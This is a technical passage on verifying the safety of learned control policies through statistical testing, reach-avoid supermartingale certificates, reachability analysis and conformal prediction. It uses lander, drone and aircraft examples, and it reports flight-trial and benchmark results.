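One test of the estimate used a drone that fails if random disturbances push it down 15 metres within five steps. The true probability of failure is $9.9 \times 10^{-12}$, or about one in 100 billion ordinary runs. With 10.1 million runs, the method estimated $8.6 \times 10^{-12}$, with a 95% interval from about a third of that value to three times it. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimated logarithm of the probability was too high by 0.7 standard errors on average, which is safer than underestimating the chance of failure.

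None of these examples involves a trained policy. The runway aircraft does not steer at all, and the drone's controller has already broken down. Such simple systems are useful for checking an estimate against a known answer, but they don't show how well an adversary would cover the failures of a neural network with hundreds of steps per run. Importance sampling also does worst on long runs. A few thousand ordinary runs are enough to test the lander's 1% requirement, so neither method is necessary. A search is more useful there for finding out why the policy fails. Once the engineers have corrected the fault, they have a new policy and have to restart the random test.

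### Flight trials of a learning controller

Even a few dozen trials on a real aircraft are a major undertaking. In *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested a controller from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) on a Cessna Citation II. Unlike the policies discussed so far, this controller learns during the flight. It fits a simple model of how the aircraft responds to its elevator, ailerons and rudder, and uses reinforcement learning to choose small changes to their positions. The long-term aim is a controller that can adapt to damage.

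The team wrote 15 specifications and tested 11 of them. It did not test resistance to wind and turbulence, the quality of the response (such as overshoot), tolerance of an engine failure, or handling qualities for pilots. So the flights tested damage only indirectly: the team extended the flaps or lowered the landing gear, which, like damage, changes how the aircraft flies.

Before the flights, a program varied the simulated aircraft's centre of gravity, inertia, damping and control effectiveness within set ranges, mostly up to 10%, until it found the combination with the largest tracking error. A second program then tuned the controller on that worst-case aircraft. In the full procedure, engineers repeat both steps until the search finds no unacceptable case, then run a Monte Carlo simulation for a statistical result. The paper reports no pass rate from that simulation. The team had also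 planned to test the flight computer against a simulated aircraft, but the aircraft model was not available in the required form, so they flew after only software simulation and ground checks.

| Campaign | Trials | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 8 | 4 |
| August 2023 | 13 | 12 |
| December 2023 | 15 | 13 |

In two of the early failures, the learned model had the wrong sign, and in at least one of them the controller commanded the opposite of what it should have. Both December failures came when the crew extended the flaps to 40 degrees and retracted them while the controller was learning, a sequence they attempted only twice.

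The 29 successes in 36 trials cannot be used to estimate a pass rate, because the controller and the tasks changed during the trials. The success rule was also loose, since a trial with an oscillating response could count as successful. Fixing these problems would not have helped much, because there were too few trials. There were 26 from the first successful flight with continuous learning onwards, and even if all 26 had succeeded, they would have shown only that the pass rate was at least 89%, with 95% confidence. Learning in flight makes a pass rate even harder to estimate, because the learning process begins anew on each flight. Each trial tests one instance of that process, not the same function that will fly later, as a trial of a fixed network would.

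Konatala and colleagues also report that, as of 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had never certified an adaptive flight control system for national airspace, though their sources for this claim are from 1992 and 2005. They add that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance covered systems that assist people or work with them, and excluded more autonomous ones such as this controller.

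### One failure in a billion hours

Requirements for critical aircraft systems are far stricter than 99%. When a requirement gives a failure rate $r$ per hour, the chance of $t$ hours without a failure is $e^{-rt}$, and the zero-failure rule becomes $t \ge 3.0/r$. Showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours with 95% confidence therefore takes about three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on a single machine.

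In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued that testing conventional software for ultra-high reliability would take impractically long. If the allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour mission, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years, even with 10,000 copies running at once. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

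Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from the bugs already found, assuming that each repair lowers the failure rate by a similar factor. For one experimental program, the extrapolated failure rate reached the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

The other approach is redundancy. If three separately written programs each fail independently on one input in a million, and a majority vote decides, the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Proving independence at the required level would take as much testing as the original problem. Independence seems even less likely for three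 policies trained in one simulator, because they would share the simulator's errors.

Simulation makes the number of hours manageable. A simulator that runs 10,000 times faster than real time could cover three billion hours in about 12 days on 1,000 computers, but the resulting failure rate would apply only to the simulated machine.

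## Verification by mathematical certificate

Repeated trials measure a policy only on the runs sampled. A mathematical proof can cover runs of any length from every starting state in a region, including states that no trial has visited. Like a simulated trial, the proof applies to a model of the machine, which engineers must write as equations, together with a distribution or bounds for the disturbances.

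A proof can also rule out a high failure rate under particular conditions, which an average can hide. The 299-run test bounds the failure probability over all test conditions together, so a policy that fails in 40% of strong-wind landings can still pass. If the state includes the wind at the start of the descent, a proof that the lander succeeds with at least 99% probability from every starting state applies to each of those winds separately.

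Bellman distributional certificates bound failure probabilities when a program can list every state. Height and speed vary continuously, so a program cannot list every state of the lander, and the certificate has to be a function of the state.

### A function that falls on average

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced such a function, called a reach-avoid supermartingale. It proves that a policy reaches a target set of states, without first entering an unsafe set, with probability at least $p$. For the lander, the target could be standing on the ground after a soft touchdown, and the unsafe set could contain every hard touchdown and every excessive tilt. The function $V$ must be continuous and meet four conditions:

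1. $V(x) \ge 0$ in every state $x$.
2. $V(x) \le 1$ in every starting state.
3. $V(x) \ge 1/(1-p)$ in every unsafe state.
4. In every state outside the target where $V(x) \le 1/(1-p)$, the expected value after the next step is lower by at least a fixed amount $\varepsilon > 0$:

$$\mathbb{E}[V(x')] \le V(x) - \varepsilon$$

For $p = 0.99$, the unsafe level is 100. A run can therefore fail only if $V$ rises from at most 1 to at least 100, but $V$ tends to decrease at every step.

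A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. If such a sequence $X_t$ is never negative, then for any level $\lambda > 0$

$$P\Big(\sup_t X_t \ge \lambda\Big) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[X_0]}{\lambda}$$

The reasoning is similar to that of Markov's inequality. If we stop each run when $V$ reaches 100, the average of $V$ starts at 1 or less and can't rise, so at most 1% of runs reach 100.

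The fixed decrease $\varepsilon$ ensures that the average run takes at most $1/\varepsilon$ steps to reach either the target or the unsafe level. Without this decrease, $V$ could stay constant forever while the lander hovered. Together with the previous result, the bound on run length shows that at least 99% of runs reach the target safely.

A small invented model shows the calculation. Suppose the lander should follow a planned speed profile, and we count in whole units how far it is from that profile. At each step, the policy brings it one unit closer with 80% probability, and a gust pushes it one unit further away with 20% probability. The lander starts at most two units off. Zero is the target, and seven units is too far to recover. Let $V$ triple with each unit:

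| Units off the profile | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V$ | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 |

From any state between 1 and 6, the expected next value is $0.8 \times V/3 + 0.2 \times 3V = 0.867V$. The smallest expected decrease is 0.044, from one unit off, so the average run lasts at most 23 steps. Since $V$ is 243 in the unsafe state, the failure probability is at most $1/243$, or 0.41%. The exact probability, from the standard formula for a random walk, is 0.09%. The certificate overestimates the risk but still proves that the controller meets the 99% requirement.

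This guarantee has no time limit and holds until the lander reaches the target. If the target set is empty and $\varepsilon = 0$, only the safety part remains, and $V$ becomes a probabilistic version of the barrier functions used in safety filters. The method cannot prove that a policy avoids the unsafe set with probability 1, because $1/(1-p)$ is not finite at $p = 1$.

### Learning the policy and the certificate together

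Guessing a suitable $V$ is rarely possible for a neural-network policy. Žikelić and colleagues therefore train a second neural network to represent $V$, and a separate program checks it:

1. PPO trains an initial policy with a reward of 1 in the target set and −1 in the unsafe set.
2. The learner trains the certificate network to meet the conditions at the points of a grid of states.
3. The checker tests the conditions over the whole state space. If they hold, the policy has its guarantee.
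4. Otherwise, the checker returns counterexamples, which are states where a condition may fail. The learner adds them to its training data and adjusts both networks, and the checker repeats its test on a finer grid.

If time runs out first, the program returns "unknown".

The checker can't test infinitely many states one by one. It relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change as its input changes. If every state lies within distance $\tau$ of a grid point, the checker requires the expected value of $V$ to fall by more than $\tau K$ at each relevant grid point, where

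$$K = L_V\,\big(L_f\,(L_\pi + 1) + 1\big)$$

and $L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the system and the policy. With values of 5, 1 and 2, for example, $K$ is 20. On a grid with $\tau = 0.001$, $V$ must then fall by more than 0.02 at the grid points, which guarantees some decrease everywhere between them. Training also penalises large Lipschitz constants, because smoother networks allow a coarser and faster grid.

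The checker must also bound the expected value of $V$, since no simple formula gives the average output of a neural network. It divides the possible disturbances into small cells, calculates the highest value $V$ could take after a disturbance from each cell, and combines these values into an upper bound.

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems with two state variables each: a linear system with limited commands, an inverted pendulum, and a task of steering between obstacles. Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 units, and each attempt was limited to three hours. The next table gives the highest probabilities they proved. The comparison method first learned a certificate for reaching the target and only afterwards calculated what it implied about safety.

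| System | Comparison method | Reach-avoid supermartingale | Repair of a briefly trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% | Failed |
| Obstacle avoidance | Failed | 90.4% | 80.9% |

The results in the first two columns started from policies trained with 100 iterations of PPO, and those in the last column from policies trained with only 20. When the learner kept these weaker policies fixed and adjusted only the certificate, it found no proof for any of the three systems. Adjusting the policy as well produced a proof for two of them. The policy and its certificate evidently need to fit each other, so engineers who wait until training is over to look for a proof may find none.

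No result reached 99%. These figures are lower bounds, though, and the policies may succeed more often than the certificates prove.

### Splitting a long task into provable steps

In their 2023 work, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, obtained more from the same certificates. Suppose $V$ falls by at least a factor $\gamma < 1$ on average at each step, and the system needs at least $N$ steps to get from a starting state to an unsafe one. The failure probability is then at most

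$$\frac{\gamma^N}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the unsafe level. In the random-walk example, $\gamma$ is 0.867 and the lander needs five gusts in a row to fail, so the bound drops from 0.41% to 0.20%.

In general, $N$ depends on how far the system can move in one step and on how steep $V$ is. For values typical of the paper's experiment, with $\gamma = 0.99$, an unsafe level of 100 bounds the failure probability at about 0.13% instead of 1%. A 1% bound requires an unsafe level of only 43, which is easier for a network to learn than 100.

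The new method was tested on a square of nine rooms, in which a randomly disturbed point had to travel from one corner room to the opposite one without touching a wall. The original method found no proof for the whole journey, and under its policy the point sometimes hit a wall. The new method splits the journey into steps between rooms and trains a policy and a certificate for each. For each step, a program searches for the highest probability of success it can prove. It then multiplies these probabilities along each route and keeps the route with the highest product. Each step had a time limit of four hours.

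The best route had three steps with proved probabilities of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which together guarantee a success probability of 33.0%. The program could not verify a step of the simplest route, which went past one corner, so a person who divided up the task by hand might have picked steps with no proof.

A guarantee of 33% is of little practical use, but it is better than none. Because the guarantees for the steps multiply, longer tasks need a stronger guarantee at each step. Proving 99% over three steps requires about 99.67% per step, which under the basic bound means an unsafe level of about 300 for each certificate.

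### Following a set of states

Reachability analysis checks safety without a certificate function. It starts from a whole set of states, such as every height between 99 and 101 m combined with every speed between 9 and 11 m/s, and calculates a set that contains every possible next state. Repeating this step gives a tube that contains every possible run from those starting states. If the tube never touches the unsafe set, none of these runs can become unsafe within the period covered.

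At each step, the program calculates which commands the network could give for the current set of states, then where those commands could take the machine. Exact sets soon become too complicated, so the program replaces them with simpler, slightly larger ones. This over-approximation keeps the proof valid, but the excess can build up over many steps.

Suppose the lander's speed error lies between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s, and the policy removes half of the error at each step. The true range after one step is 0.4 to 0.6 m/s. A program that calculates $e - 0.5e$ with simple intervals treats the two uses of $e$ as if they could have different values. It subtracts the largest correction, 0.6, from the smallest error, 0.8, and the smallest correction, 0.4, from the largest error, 1.2. This gives a range of 0.2 to 0.8 m/s. The true range halves in width at every step, while the calculated one grows by half.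 After ten steps, the true range is 0.0004 m/s wide, but the calculated one is 23 m/s wide, too wide to prove anything about the landing.

Better tools account for the fact that both terms contain the same error. They may describe each set by polynomials in the starting values or bound the network's output between two linear functions of its input. They can also split the starting set into smaller pieces, which reduces the excess but multiplies the computation.

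### The 2026 verification competition

An annual workshop compares such tools on neural-network controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the eighth edition, in which four tools took on the same 12 benchmarks as the year before, all on the same hardware. The organisers publish the code and do not rank the tools. Four benchmarks give an idea of the scale:

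| Benchmark | State variables | Controller | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | Keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car in front brakes |
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 3 hidden layers of 20 neurons | Reach a small region within 5 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 1 hidden layer of 500 neurons | Reach a small region within 10 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | 9 networks, each with 5 hidden layers of 20 neurons | Avoid a near mid-air collision |

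These are real feedback loops with more state variables than those in the supermartingale tests, but the starting sets are small. The unicycle starts within a square 0.05 units wide, with its heading and speed each within a range of 0.01. Covering a square one unit wide and ranges of 0.1 in heading and speed would take 40,000 such sets. A program can check them in parallel, and some tools can handle larger sets, but each additional variable multiplies the work.

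The tools differ in how they limit over-approximation. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which are sets described by polynomials. It first simulates random runs to look for a violation and attempts a proof only if it finds none. CROWN-Reach calculates linear bounds on the network, combines them with polynomial approximations of the machine's motion, and splits the starting set where the result is too loose. JuliaReach also uses polynomials with error bounds for the motion. Immrax can run on graphics processors and help train networks, but it supports only controllers that respond continuously.

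The competition's benchmarks generally hold each command for a fixed time, such as 0.1 s for cruise control, but immrax analyses a continuous version without the hold. Holding commands adds delay to the feedback loop, so a proof for the continuous version does not automatically apply to the controller the benchmark specifies.

The tools have become faster. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) noted better verification results than the year before and speed-ups of up to ten times. The problem remains hard, since even verifying a neural network on its own is NP-complete.

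A reachability proof assumes that disturbances stay within stated bounds. Like a safety filter's proof, it therefore implies a pass rate only once engineers know how often those bounds hold.

### Ranking a new run against earlier ones

When engineers lack a trustworthy model, conformal prediction lets them derive error bounds from data. It requires only that the new run and the earlier calibration runs be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this requirement.

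Suppose engineers record the touchdown speeds of $n$ calibration landings and want a speed that the next landing will exceed with a probability of at most $\alpha$. They sort the speeds and take the one at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counting from the slowest. For $\alpha = 1\%$ and $n = 99$, this is position 99, the hardest landing. The next landing is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1% chance of being the hardest of all. With fewer than 99 calibration landings, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so no finite bound is possible.

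The 99 landings give a weaker guarantee than the 299-run zero-failure test, because the 1% is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have drawn. The engineers have only one of these sets. There is a 37% chance that the hardest of its 99 landings is below the true 99th percentile, in which case the next landing exceeds the bound with a probability above 1%. In about 5% of calibration sets, that probability is above 3%. The zero-failure test needs three times as many runs because it limits the chance of drawing a set for which the probability is above 1% to 5%.

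More calibration data brings the probability of exceeding the bound closer to 1%. With 9,999 landings, this probability is still above 1% for roughly half of all calibration sets, but it is rarely above 1.2%.

### Conformal Safety Analysis

In February 2026, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, combined conformal prediction with reachability analysis for machines whose equations of motion are unknown. Their Conformal Safety Analysis has four steps:

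1. A neural network learns to predict the next state from the current state and command. Its training gives more weight to the variables that the safety limits depend on.
2. The policy flies 1,000 calibration runs. Conformal prediction turns the network's errors on these runs into a tube around each predicted run, wide enough to contain the whole real run with 90% probability.
3. From 2,000 new starting states, the program predicts a run, adds the tube, and checks whether it touches an unsafe state.
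4. A formula converts the share of tubes that stay safe into a lower bound on the probability of a safe run.

If $s$ is that share, $N$ the number of starting states, $\alpha$ the chance that a run leaves its tube, and $\delta$ an allowance for sampling error, the bound is

$$\left(s - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$$

Ma and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 and $\delta$ to 0.05. With these settings, the bound is only 82.9% even if all 2,000 tubes stay safe. A 99% guarantee would need much stricter settings. For example, with $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 0.004, all of about 750,000 starting states would have to pass.

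The formula also assumes that the tube contains at least 90% of runs from every starting state. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees 90% only on average across starting states, so the runs that leave the tube could mostly come from starts that pass the check. Subtracting $\alpha$ from the share of safe tubes, instead of multiplying that share by $1-\alpha$, would allow for this. The difference is small when nearly all tubes are safe, but when half are safe, subtracting lowers the bound from 45% to 40%, before the other two corrections.

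The method is also harder to apply to long runs. The simplest way to cover a whole run is to divide the 10% equally among its steps. In a 50-step run, each step gets 0.2%, which requires at least 499 calibration runs. With 1,000 calibration runs, this approach can cover at most 100 steps. Ma and colleagues also tried calibrating whole runs directly, which usually gave nearly the same result and did slightly worse on one drone task.

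A related method, ReCORS, trains policies by rewarding performance and penalising tubes that are wide or enter unsafe states. It starts with short runs and lengthens them as training progresses. Tests compared ReCORS with five other safe reinforcement learning methods in seven settings: balancing a pole, following a lane, three drone tasks, a simulated car driving to a goal, and a running robot. The car had 72 input variables, far more than the systems in the supermartingale tests.

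On the pole-balancing task, none of the other methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, or one second. ReCORS kept a strong guarantee for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. On the drone tasks, some competitors matched its guarantees for long periods, but only because their drones learned to stay almost still, which earned very little reward. On the running robot, two methods earned more than ReCORS, but one was the least safe of all the methods and the other had clearly weaker guarantees. ReCORS also broke few limits in much longer simulated runs, where the analysis gives no guarantee.

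Part of ReCORS's advantage may come from its policies being easier to predict. A policy gets a low guaranteed level if it is dangerous or if the learned model predicts it badly, and only ReCORS trained its policies to keep the tubes narrow. But the simulated violation rates roughly agree with the guaranteed levels, which suggests that the safety difference is real.

For a plain reliability requirement, though, counting failures would be simpler. The calibration runs use the actual system and start from the required distribution. If none of the 1,000 runs had broken a limit, the zero-failure rule would give a pass rate of at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, without any learned model. Conformal Safety Analysis is more useful for showing which starting states leave little room for error and for providing a training signal before failures occur.

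### Objections to certificates

The most obvious limitation is that the systems are small. A grid with $\tau = 0.001$ over a square three units wide has about nine million points. With four state variables over the same range, it has about 1.3 quadrillion, and a lander that moves in three dimensions and rotates has at least twelve variables. Splitting a task into steps shortens each proof but does not reduce the number of variables. Engineers could instead prove only that a simple backup controller keeps the vertical speed within limits, use that controller as the fallback in a safety filter, and test the rest of the behaviour by repeated trials. Reachability tools also avoid covering the whole state space with a grid, so they can handle somewhat larger systems when the starting set is small.

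A proof can also be correct and still mislead if the model is wrong. In the random-walk example, suppose gusts push the lander away at 30% of steps when the model assumes 20%. The true failure probability is then 1.2%, almost three times the proved bound of 0.41%, and the lander fails its requirement. A simulator with the wrong gusts would mislead engineers in the same way, and a proof at least makes its assumptions explicit. Engineers can also use a proof to find how much error it tolerates. Here $V$ still falls on average for any gust probability below 25%, so engineers who are sure of that limit don't need the exact value. Calibration on real runs further reduces the dependence on a model, but Ma and colleagues still assume that the controller can observe the full state, which isn't possible for a lander with noisy sensors.

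Conservatism matters less if the proved bound meets the requirement, because the true failure probability cannot be higher than the bound. It matters more when the proof falls short, because a policy certified at 93.3% might succeed in 94% or 99.99% of runs, and a policy may be safe even if the verifier returns "unknown". Engineers can run a few hundred trials to find out whether to improve the policy or look for a tighter proof. Conservatism may also reduce performance, since training that favours provable policies can produce smooth, predictable behaviour that earns less reward.

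The last objection is to methods that use a certificate's conditions only as training penalties. A network can satisfy the conditions at every sampled state and violate them between samples, so a small training loss doesn't prove that they hold everywhere. Žikelić and colleagues (2023) make this point about an earlier method that learned a barrier function without verifying it. Such penalties can still improve the policy. The repair experiment succeeded on two systems only because training also applied the certificate's conditions to the policy, but the guarantee came from the checker's separate test. Ma and colleagues likewise use a network to estimate the width of the tubes during training, but calculate the final widths from calibration runs.
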